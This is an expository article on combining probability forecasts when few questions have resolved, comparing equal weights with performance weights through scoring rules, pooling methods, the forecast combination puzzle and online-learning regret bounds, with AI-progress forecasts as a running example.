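# Weighted versus equal-weight aggregation of probability forecasts when few questions have resolved

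## Combining probability forecasts when few outcomes are known

Forecast aggregation combines several probabilities for the same event into one. The forecasters may be people, statistical models or AI systems. The simplest method gives every forecaster equal weight. The main alternative, performance weighting, gives more weight to forecasters who scored well on resolved questions (those with known outcomes). This requires a track record, which is often very short for a new subject.

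A question about mathematics shows the difficulty. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median answer for 2030 among 277 domain experts was about 20%, but a quarter of them said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. The panel's superforecasters, recruited for their high accuracy in earlier contests, had nearly the same median. One of them, Dan Mayland, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* why he put the chance at 40%.

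Anyone who needs a single forecast for 2030 will want to know which of these people to trust. The panel's own record can't yet be used to judge this, because no question in that wave is due to resolve before the end of 2027. The superforecasters have track records, but mostly on geopolitics.

A question can also resolve long after the event it concerns. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until the equations break down. Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the question resolves on reports from the Clay Institute, and a majority of five mathematicians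 must agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. Mayland had noticed that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it counts a problem as solved. For the one problem it has recognised as solved so far, the wait was seven years. On his reading a "yes" cannot come before the autumn of 2028, so he gave only a 2% probability to a "yes" by the 2027 deadline. He will probably score better on this question than someone who foresaw the solution but overlooked the waiting period.

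### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Mayland's 40% forecast for 2030 will score (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the answer is yes and 0.4² = 0.16 if it is no. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. A 40% forecast scores ln 0.4 = −0.92 if the event happens and ln 0.6 = −0.51 if it doesn't.

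Both scores reward people for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report doesn't affect the last term, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, use the same decomposition to measure a forecaster's accuracy by the distance from the true probabilities. Her expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive below q, zero at q and negative above it, so reporting q again gives the best expected score.

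The Brier and log scores diverge for forecasts near 0 and 1. The Brier score can never exceed 1, but someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Analysts who use the log score therefore often keep forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1.

A prize for first place can remove this incentive to report honestly. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event has a 50% chance and faces two rivals who report 10% and 90%. If only one event is scored, an honest report of 50% can never win, so she does better to exaggerate. Weighting forecasters by rank encourages the same exaggeration.

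A single score also carries little information when the probabilities are low. For 2027, the median expert gave a probability of 10% and Mayland gave 2%. Mayland's Brier score will be just under 0.01 better than the median expert's if the answer is no, and 0.15 worse if it is yes.

### Pools and weights are separate choices

The linear pool is the weighted or unweighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces it as a formal method to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961. The median is the middle forecast, regardless of how far away the others are. The logarithmic pool converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages those and converts the result back to a probability. With equal weights, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

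The logarithmic pool responds much more to confident forecasts than the linear pool does. If one forecaster says 20% and another says 1%, the linear pool gives 10.5% and the logarithmic pool 4.8%. If the second forecaster drops to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only to about 10%, while the logarithmic pool falls to 1.6%. This sensitivity helps when the confident forecaster knows something and hurts when she doesn't. If she says 0%, the logarithmic pool gives 0% for any forecast below 100% from the other forecaster.

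Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. Extremizing can help because forecasters may have different evidence. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give the example of several forecasters who each say 90% based on different evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the combined forecast should be above 90%, but their average or median is still 90%. If the starting odds were even and two such forecasters had fully independent evidence, their odds of 9 to 1 would multiply to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If both had relied on the same article, the combined forecast should stay at 90%.

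Satopää and Ungar prove a general version of this for reliable forecasters. A forecaster is reliable if events to which she gives 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Any weighted average of different reliable forecasts is underconfident, meaning that it lies too close to the base rate, the frequency with which such events happen overall. If the forecasters were overconfident, their average would need to be moved away from the base rate less, or not at all.

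It also corrects the usual recipe, which pushes the average forecast away from 50%. The push should be away from the base rate, which need not be 50%. In its example, a region gets rain on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, pushing it away from the base rate raises it, whereas the usual recipe lowers it.

The choice of pool does not determine whose forecasts should get more weight. The table treats the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the experts' answers for 2030 (10%, 20% and 50%) as the forecasts of three forecasters. It combines them first with equal weights and then with 60% of the weight on the forecaster most confident in AI.

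| Method | Equal weights | 60% weight on the forecaster at 50%, 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 27% | 36% |
| Median | 20% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 23% | 33% |
| Logarithmic pool, log-odds multiplied by 1.5 | 14% | 25% |

Either choice can move the answer by ten points or more. The rain problem also affects the last row. Only one Millennium problem has been solved since the Clay Institute announced the prizes in 2000, and Mayland points out that the problems are on average about a century old. If the five-year base rate is below 23%, extremizing should move the equal-weight logarithmic pool up, not down to 14%. So extremizing needs a base rate and a strength, and neither is easy to estimate when few questions have resolved.

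### What an average gains without a track record

Even without past data, equal weighting has one advantage. When forecasters disagree, their average forecast has a lower squared error than the mean of their individual squared errors. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% average 30%. If the event happens, the two forecasts have squared errors of 0.81 and 0.25, a mean of 0.53, while the average forecast has a squared error of 0.49. If it doesn't, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, a mean of 0.13, while the average forecast's is 0.09. The gain is 0.04 in both cases, which is the square of each forecaster's distance from the average (0.2).

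This is an identity. Write each forecaster's error as her distance from the average plus the average's own error. When these sums are squared and averaged over the forecasters, the cross terms cancel, because the distances from the average add up to zero. What remains is:

Brier score of the average = mean Brier score of the members − mean squared distance of the members from the average.

The linear pool therefore scores better than its members do on average whenever they disagree, whatever the outcome. It can still do worse than the best member, as it did when the event happened and the forecaster at 50% scored far better. Under the log score, the linear and logarithmic pools also never do worse than the members' mean score.

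The median has no such guarantee. With the three forecasters in the table, a yes would give the median a Brier score of 0.64, against a mean of 0.57 for its members. It often does well all the same. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation on the 38 questions (of 172) that had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

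The identity also holds for a weighted average, provided that both terms on the right use the same weights. Suppose two forecasters differ by 0.4 on every question. The spread term lowers the pool's Brier score by 0.04 with equal weights, by 0.0256 with weights of 80% and 20%, and by nothing with full weight on one forecaster. The 80/20 pool therefore scores better than the equal-weight pool only if the favoured forecaster's average Brier score is more than 0.048 lower than the other's. Someone who sets weights has to judge from past scores whether a gap of that size is real, and the error in that estimate can worsen the pool's score by more than the weighting improves it.

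### Too few questions, or too many alike

When few questions have resolved, luck outweighs differences of this size. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, chance gives the gap between their average Brier scores over N independent questions a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. For forecasters who differ by 0.1, that is at most 0.01 over 100 questions, so a gap starts to suggest skill once it passes 0.02. In two tournaments the paper describes, first and third place were less than 0.01 apart.

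The same bound applies to the 80/20 example. After ten questions, the standard deviation due to luck can be as large as 0.13, more than twice the gap of 0.048 needed to justify the weights. It could take about 280 questions before a gap of 0.048 was two standard deviations above zero.

Simulations of a real contest support the same conclusion. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) estimates that a contest would need about 576 matches for the winner to win 95% of the time, if the winner's forecasts were exactly the true probabilities. Under the same assumption about the entrant who came third, that entrant would need about 1,024. These comparisons are among very good forecasters, and a plainly bad one would be identifiable after fewer matches.

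Many resolved questions can still provide little evidence if their outcomes share a cause. Frongillo and colleagues start from the extreme case, in which every event in a set turns out the same way, so the whole set provides only as much evidence as one event. If m events fall into separate blocks of b, and all the events in a block turn out the same way, they provide as much evidence as m/b events.

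In a subtler example from the same paper, the events have a hidden common cause. A single random draw sets the probability of every event to either 25% or 75%. Nobody can know the result in advance, so the right forecast for each event is 50%. Over a long run, though, a forecaster who says 50% will lose to a rival who always gives the probability that happened to be drawn. That rival made one lucky guess but appears to have dozens of successes.

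AI milestones are much like this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025 and ten questions resolved. Five of the ten were about scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), and Epoch AI notes that these scores are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. A single model, OpenAI's o3, raised the best score on a software benchmark from 55% to 71.7% and on a mathematics benchmark from 2% to 24%.

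The effective number of questions is the number of independent questions that would carry as much evidence as the related ones. If every pair of n questions has correlation ρ, it is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The formula follows from a standard result on the variance of an average, which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to people's ratings of AI answers. At ρ = 0.3, ten questions are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.3. Adding more questions of the same kind cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 3⅓ here. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes a similar correction for benchmark questions that come in clusters, such as one question translated into many languages, so that a cluster with perfectly correlated scores counts as a single observation.

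For setting weights, the relevant ρ is the correlation across questions in the gap between two forecasters' scores, which can differ from the correlation between outcomes. A common cause pushes all the gaps in the same direction if one forecaster is more bullish on every question, but much of its effect cancels if each is more bullish on about half of them. The Epoch AI review suggests that the first, less convenient pattern is common in AI forecasting, since people who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores.

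The older literature gives only a rough idea of how much this matters in practice. McAndrew and colleagues report that more advanced methods had brought marginal improvements over equal weights. But of the 53 articles they reviewed, only 22 evaluated forecasts with a formal measure of accuracy, and more than half combined fewer than ten experts. A useful test sets the weights using resolved questions, then scores the weighted and equal-weight pools on later ones. Such tests need to establish whether performance weights score better early on, by how much, and after how many resolved questions.

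## Why estimated weights can lose to equal weights

Economists have compared estimated weights with equal weights for more than fifty years, mostly on point forecasts, which give a single number, such as next quarter's growth rate, instead of a probability. Averages weighted by past errors have often been less accurate than the plain average.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Bates and Granger started this line of work in 1969 with an example about air travel, reprinted in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026). Two statistical methods forecast the passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. Their mean squared errors were 196 and 188, while the average of the two forecasts had a mean squared error of 150. In July, for instance, one method was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so the average was 7 too high.

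Bates and Granger also derived the weights that minimise the expected squared error, given the size of each forecaster's errors and the correlation between those errors. In practice these weights often did worse than equal weights, although in theory they can't, because equal weights are among the options. Stock and Watson compared many weighting schemes in 2004, and *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best ones often made little or no use of past data. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle.

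Estimated weights sometimes beat equal weights. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (Van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) reports that they did so for analysts' forecasts of company revenue. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) may better represent the typical case. It used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters to form all 6,648 groups of three people who had forecast GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. On quarters not used to set the weights, the plain average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups, even though each group shared more than ten years of outcomes.

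### What the best weights could gain

Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with variance 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second. If the first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is w² + 1.5(1 − w)². This is smallest where its slope, 2w − 3(1 − w), is zero, which is at w = 0.6. The best weights, 0.6 and 0.4, give a variance of 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. Equal weights give 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625.

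Averaging the two forecasts with equal weights cuts the variance from 1, for the better forecaster alone, to 0.625. The best weights, which require knowing both variances exactly, cut it by another 0.025, or 4%. This further reduction grows quickly as the gap between the variances widens. If the second variance is r times the first, the best weights reduce the variance by a fraction ((r − 1)/(r + 1))² compared with equal weights, which is 11% at r = 2 and 36% at r = 4. Equal weights give a lower variance than the better forecaster alone until r reaches 3.

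In the GDP survey, Elliott and Liao found that most pairs of forecasters had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors. They then drew random sets of positive correlations for groups of forecasters with equal variances. In the great majority of draws, the best weights, even if known exactly, would have improved on the plain average by less than 5%. If all the correlations are equal too, the plain average is the best combination, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes.

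### What it costs to estimate them

Nobody knows the variances exactly, so an estimated weight will vary by chance around 0.6. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that if the errors in the weight are independent of the forecasts being combined, they increase the combined forecast's variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In the example, that difference has a variance of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A weight with a standard deviation of 0.1, which usually falls between 0.5 and 0.7, therefore adds 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025. This cancels the whole gain over equal weights, so using 0.5 every time would do just as well.

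Elliott and Liao give a formula for how long a record estimated weights need to beat equal weights. When a regression sets the weights of m forecasters from T past outcomes, estimation raises the expected squared error by a fraction of at least (m − 1)/T. With two forecasters, the increase is 0.6/T in absolute terms, or 0.025 at T = 24. After ten outcomes, the estimated weights have an expected squared error of 0.66, and equal weights are clearly better. The increase grows with the number of forecasters. With seven forecasters and 100 outcomes it is 6%, which is more than the possible gain from weighting in nearly all of Elliott and Liao's random draws.

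Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, had already blamed this kind of error, using simulations and a fresh look at one of Stock and Watson's studies. They also support the common advice to ignore the correlations between forecasters and weight each one by the inverse of her mean squared error. Claeskens and colleagues simulated weighting two forecasters with and without an estimate of their correlation, using 30 past outcomes. When the forecasters were equally good, estimating the correlation raised the error variance by 3–4% over equal weights, while ignoring it raised the variance only slightly. When one forecaster's error variance was more than twice the other's, both kinds of estimated weight cut the error variance by about 15%.

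Correlation between the forecasters' errors can increase the possible gain from weighting while making the best weight harder to estimate. If the errors in the two-forecaster example have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the first forecaster rises to 0.70 and the possible gain roughly doubles, to 0.049. But after ten outcomes the standard deviation of the estimated weight is about 0.26, compared with 0.15 when the errors are independent, and equal weights still do better. Above a correlation of 0.82, the best weight on the weaker forecaster is negative.

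Correlation between questions does more harm, because T is the number of independent outcomes. If the gaps between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.3 between any two questions, the effective number of questions never exceeds 3⅓, so it can't reach the break-even point of 24.

There is some disagreement about how much estimation error explains. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that errors in the weights add nothing, to a first approximation, to the chance variation in a combination's measured accuracy. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) reported a similar result for forecasts of whole probability distributions. Both results concern long records and seem compatible with the earlier explanation. Expected error changes little near the best weights, so the error added by estimating them shrinks in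 proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of outcomes. The chance variation in an average score shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T. The added error is therefore negligible relative to the chance variation when the record is long enough, but it is about 10% with ten outcomes and two forecasters.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists other possible explanations. Sudden changes in the economy can make old weights obsolete, and the forecasts may be so weak that the best weights are close to equal anyway.

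### From point forecasts to probabilities

Almost all of these results concern point forecasts and squared error. The Brier score is a squared error, so the algebra carries over to the linear pool if each forecaster reports the true probability plus independent noise. The amount of luck in the record is different, though. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), or 0.25 at even odds, because the outcome is random, and this luck affects every forecaster's score on the same question.

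Two forecasters who typically miss the true probability by 20 and 24.5 percentage points have error variances of 0.04 and 0.06. The ratio is the same as before, so the best weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. On questions with even odds, these weights improve the pool's expected Brier score from 0.275 to 0.274. By Elliott and Liao's formula, estimating the weights now adds 0.274/T to the expected score, which moves the break-even point from 24 outcomes to 274. For forecasters who typically miss by 10 and 12 points, the break-even point is about 1,300 outcomes.

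After ten questions, a regression weight in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.52, so it could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, or outside that range. The weighted pool's expected Brier score is 0.30, compared with 0.29 for the better forecaster alone and 0.275 for an equal-weight average of the two.

Weighting by the inverse of the Brier score is much safer but has little effect. The two forecasters' expected Brier scores of 0.29 and 0.31 give weights of 0.52 and 0.48, which improve the pool's score by about 0.0003.

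*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a result that applies directly to probabilities and needs no outcomes. It covers a family of scores that includes the Brier score. If all forecasters have the same expected score, the best fixed weights maximise the expected disagreement within the pool. This follows from the identity for the Brier score of an average, in which disagreement lowers the score. For two forecasters, this means equal weights. But if there are three and two of them always agree, the third should get half the weight and the other two a quarter each. An organiser can see that two forecasters always agree before any question has resolved.

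### How many questions separate two forecasters

Weighting forecasters by performance is based on the assumption that we can tell from their records who is better. Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.02 lower than another's, and assume that the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After N independent questions, the measured gap in their average scores has a standard error of 0.15/√N.

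To pass the usual 5% threshold, a measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. With a per-question standard deviation of 0.15, a measured gap of 0.02 reaches that threshold at N = (1.96 × 0.15/0.02)², or about 216 questions. But the measured gap falls below the true gap as often as above it, so a test on 216 questions would miss a true gap of 0.02 half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which takes about 440 questions.

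| Resolved questions | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the better forecaster is ahead | Chance that her lead passes the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 | 66% | 6% |
| 50 | 0.021 | 83% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 91% | 27% |
| 216 | 0.010 | 98% | 50% |
| 440 | 0.007 | over 99% | 80% |

The third column supports unequal weights more than the fourth does. After ten questions, the forecaster with the better score is the better forecaster about two times in three. This is weak evidence, but it could justify a small move away from equal weights, which is the idea behind shrinkage. It could hardly justify a large one.

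By the bound in *Who has the best probabilities?*, the assumed standard deviation of 0.15 fits forecasters who typically differ by about 15 percentage points on questions near even odds. If the standard deviation were half as large, a quarter as many questions would be enough. But 0.02 is a large gap for two forecasters who differ by 15 points. If their errors are independent, one must miss the true probability by only about 4 points and the other by about 15. Telling more evenly matched forecasters apart would take a longer record.

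The same paper compares a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who is always off by 10 points. When every true probability is 50%, the second has a 16% chance of scoring better over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated pairs of forecasters on 100 questions with a range of true probabilities. A forecaster whose typical error was 10 points beat one whose typical error was 15 points 78% of the time, and one whose typical error was 20 points 92% of the time.

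*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study by a staff member of the forecasting site Metaculus, also found cases in which a test on 100 questions would detect a real difference in skill less than half the time. One reader objected that this might only mean that the difference was small. The objection has some force for setting weights, since equal weights lose little when the difference in skill is small.

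### The winner of a large contest

The more forecasters there are, the more likely the one with the best score was lucky. Aldous simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions. Each entrant's forecasts were too high or too low by a fixed amount, with the direction chosen at random for each question. This amount ranged evenly from zero for the best entrant to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best entrants never won.

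The best entrants give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. The other entrants' scores vary more, and a few do well by luck. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster then gets a total Brier score of exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random can expect a total of 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. Among 300 entrants, Aldous expects the luckiest to finish about three standard deviations better than their expected score, at around 23, which beats the perfect forecaster's 25.

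The paradox depends on some entrants being extremely accurate. When Aldous let the errors range from 15 to 45 points instead, accurate entrants won more often than inaccurate ones, but the very best still won less often than one might expect.

Aldous points out that the model unrealistically treats forecasters' errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Assuming independence therefore makes the plain average look more accurate than it would be in practice. In the first simulation, the average of all 300 forecasts would miss the true probability by only about one percentage point on questions near even odds, because the individual errors cancel, while the entrant with the best record would typically miss by about ten.

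There is still evidence that some forecasters are more skilled than others. Aldous quotes research by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which uses two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, also found that people with accurate records tend to remain accurate. A long record can identify a good group of forecasters even when it can't identify the best person in it. A rule that quickly moves most of the weight to the current leader has to identify the best person, which is harder, and has to do so from a much shorter record.

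### Learning the best possible rule

In *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, Lin and Chen (2023) study how many resolved questions are needed to learn the best rule for combining forecasts. This rule need not be a weighted average, and it gives the correct probability of the event given all the forecasts. In their model, each of n forecasters sees one of m possible signals and reports the correct probability given that signal. They seek a rule whose forecasts have a mean squared difference of at most ε from those of the best rule.

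If the signals can depend on each other in any way, the number of questions needed is at least on the order of m^(n−2)/ε, and on the order of mⁿ/ε² questions are enough. All of Lin and Chen's bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. For ten forecasters, five possible signals and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is on the order of 39 million questions. The number grows exponentially with the number of forecasters because the best rule depends on how often each combination of signals occurs when the event happens and when it doesn't.

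Far fewer questions are needed if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the outcome is known, one forecaster's signal gives no further information about another's. On the order of 1/ε² questions are then enough, and at least on the order of 1/ε are necessary, however many forecasters there are. For ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and 1/ε is 100.

This is because the form of the best rule is now known. The rule multiplies the n forecasters' odds together and divides the product by the base-rate odds n − 1 times, so only the base rate has to be learned. If two such forecasters both say 40%, the combined probability is 64% when the base rate is 20%, and 31% when the base rate is 50%. As with extremizing, the base rate determines whether the combined probability should be higher or lower than the individual forecasts.

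Both sets of bounds assume that past and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution, and that every forecaster is reliable. These assumptions favor methods that learn from data, and Lin and Chen expect such methods to do worse without them. Conditional independence is also hard to justify when forecasters share sources. However, the exponential bound does not rule out learning a weighted average, which has only n − 1 unknown weights. Because of this simplicity, even the best weighted average may perform worse than the best rule.

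### Restricting the weights or correcting a shared error

Restricting the values that weights can take can limit the damage from noisy estimates. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual restrictions. Requiring the weights to add up to one keeps the combination unbiased if every forecaster is unbiased. Banning negative weights prevents the combination from subtracting one forecast from another. Imposing both restrictions has a similar effect to shrinking the estimated variances and correlations of the forecasts, which makes extreme weights less likely.

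These restrictions also keep the combined forecast a valid probability, because weights that are never negative and add up to one always give a number between the lowest and highest forecasts. Without the restrictions, the result can fall outside the range of 0% to 100%. If the errors in the two-forecaster example had a correlation of 0.9, the best weights would be about 1.35 and −0.35, which would combine forecasts of 90% and 50% into 104%.

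Elliott and Liao suggest a stricter limit. They prove that, for equally accurate forecasters with no negative correlations or weights, the plain average falls furthest behind the best combination in a case where that combination drops some forecasters and averages the rest. They therefore search the past data for the group of forecasters whose plain average did best. The table gives mean squared errors from their simulations with five forecasters and 100 past outcomes.

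| Group of five forecasters | Best weights, known exactly | Plain average | Regression weights | Best group in past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with independent errors, three near-copies of each other | 1.500 | 1.655 | 1.563 | 1.522 |
| Four with independent errors, one partly redundant | 1.250 | 1.278 | 1.301 | 1.295 |

Choosing a group beats regression in both rows, but it beats the plain average only when there are several near-copies to remove. A hundred outcomes can be enough to identify them, but with only ten, comparing the forecasts themselves would be safer.

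To avoid learning from the short record alone, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, train a neural network on many simulated time series to combine two standard forecasting methods, and then apply it to real series. The network did about as well as equal weights, and in some cases better. This approach needs simulations that resemble the real problem, which are easier to produce for economic series than for one-off events.

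No set of weights that adds up to one can remove an error that all the forecasters share. If two forecasters say 20% and 30% when the true probability is 50%, every average of the two is at least 20 points too low. Liu and Vasnev propose to correct the combined forecast instead of changing the weights. In Bates and Granger's example, the averaged forecast was too high in every month from May to December 1953. Liu and Vasnev adjust each new forecast by half of the previous month's error. In November the average had been 12 too high, so they lower the December forecast by 6, which leaves it 4 too high instead of 10. Over the year, this reduces the mean squared error by 31%, from 150 to 103, which is a larger reduction than the 20% that came from combining the two methods.

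In tests on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the correction often improved the plain average and made estimated weights competitive where they had done badly before. Correcting by half of the last error was again a good starting point. The benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead or when the latest available error was old.

This method is for point forecasts and does not carry over to single yes-or-no questions, where most of the error is luck. If an event forecast at 20% happens, the error is 80 percentage points, and adding half of it would raise the next forecast by 40 points. The average error over many questions is a better guide, and it requires estimating only one number, however many forecasters there are. But over ten independent questions near even odds, luck alone gives that average a standard deviation of 16 points. Correcting for the full average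 error would help only if the forecasters' shared bias were larger than that, although a partial correction could help with a smaller bias. If the ten questions are related, a single surprise can shift all the errors in the same direction and look like a bias.

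## What online learning guarantees over the first few questions

The calculations so far mostly treat resolved questions as independent draws from a stable source. Online learning, a branch of machine learning in which forecasts and outcomes arrive one at a time, doesn't need that assumption. Its strongest guarantees hold for every possible sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one designed to mislead. They limit regret, which is how much worse a combination scores in total than a benchmark, usually the forecaster who ends up with the best score.

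### Exponential weights

The standard method, exponential weights, starts by giving every forecaster the same weight. When a question resolves, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is the forecaster's Brier score on that question and η is the learning rate. It then divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to one, and uses them for the next question.

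Suppose an optimist always says 80%, a second forecaster always says 50%, and a sceptic always says 20%. The first three questions resolve yes, no and yes. With a learning rate of 2, the first outcome multiplies the optimist's weight by exp(−2 × 0.04) = 0.92, the second forecaster's by exp(−2 × 0.25) = 0.61 and the sceptic's by exp(−2 × 0.64) = 0.28. After rescaling, their weights are 51%, 34% and 15%.

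| Question | Weight on 80% | Weight on 50% | Weight on 20% | Weighted average | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 2 | 51% | 34% | 15% | 61% | no | 0.37 |
| 3 | 29% | 42% | 29% | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 4 | 45% | 42% | 13% | 59% | | |

After three questions, the weighted average has a total score of 0.87. The optimist has the best total, 0.72, so the regret is 0.15. The plain average of the three forecasts is always 50%, for a total of 0.75. In this example, reweighting the forecasts after the first outcome only made the second forecast worse.

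The ratio of two forecasters' weights depends only on the difference between their total scores. With a learning rate of 2, a forecaster who leads by D points gets exp(2D) times the other's weight. In the earlier example, one forecaster is better by 0.02 points per question, and the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After ten questions, the difference in skill adds 0.2 points to her lead, which alone would give weights of 60% and 40%. But luck gives the lead a standard deviation of 0.47 points, and a lead of that size would give weights of 72% and 28%. The early weights therefore mostly reflect luck. A lower learning rate keeps them closer to equal, much as shrinkage does.

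### What the best guarantee is worth early on

Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, found a guaranteed limit on regret for the Brier score. They add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which gives twice the one-sided score used here. On their scale, regret to the best of N forecasters never exceeds ln N, with a learning rate of 1. On the one-sided scale, the limit is (ln N)/2, with a learning rate of 2. No method can guarantee a lower limit for sequences of every length.

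The guarantee depends on a property called mixability, which Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, define and extend. A loss is mixable if, for some learning rate η and any set of forecasts and weights, there is a single combined forecast whose loss is at most

−(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ exp(−η × lossᵢ)

whatever the outcome. Here wᵢ is the weight of forecaster i. The sum in this expression is the fraction of the total weight that remains after the question, before rescaling. Adding up the losses over all questions therefore multiplies these fractions together, and the combination's total loss is at most −(1/η) times the logarithm of all the weight that remains at the end.

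The best forecaster started with weight 1/N, so her remaining weight is exp(−ηL)/N, where L is her total loss. The total remaining weight is at least this much. Substituting it into the limit gives a bound of L + (ln N)/η, so the regret is at most (ln N)/η. For the one-sided Brier score, η can be as high as 2. For the log score it is 1, which makes the method ordinary Bayesian updating.

The combined forecast that achieves this guarantee differs slightly from the weighted average. Let g₁ be the value of the expression above if the event happens and g₀ its value if it doesn't. For yes-or-no questions, Vovk and Zhdanov's rule gives a forecast of ½ + (g₀ − g₁)/2. In the example, this is 59.7% for the second question, while the weighted average is 60.7%. The best guarantee that Vovk and Zhdanov report for the weighted average is four times weaker, 2 ln N, and needs a learning rate of ½. The two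 rules did about equally well on bookmakers' odds for football matches, so the weaker guarantee need not mean worse forecasts.

The table shows how much the stronger guarantee promises.

| Forecasters | Limit on total regret | Per question over 10 | Per question over 100 | Per question over 1,000 | Questions needed to get below 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.0055 | 0.0005 | 28 |
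| 10 | 1.15 | 0.115 | 0.012 | 0.0012 | 58 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 0.230 | 0.023 | 0.0023 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 0.345 | 0.035 | 0.0035 | 173 |

Someone who always says 50% trails even a perfect forecaster by at most 0.25 per question. With 100 forecasters and ten questions, the best guarantee in online learning is 0.23 per question, which is hardly any better. Over 1,000 questions it is 0.0023, which is smaller than most differences in skill that matter.

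These are worst cases, and the actual regret is often much smaller, as in the three-question example. But over the first few questions, the guarantee is too weak to be a reason to prefer exponential weights to equal weights. Only evidence about how much forecasters differ could justify that preference.

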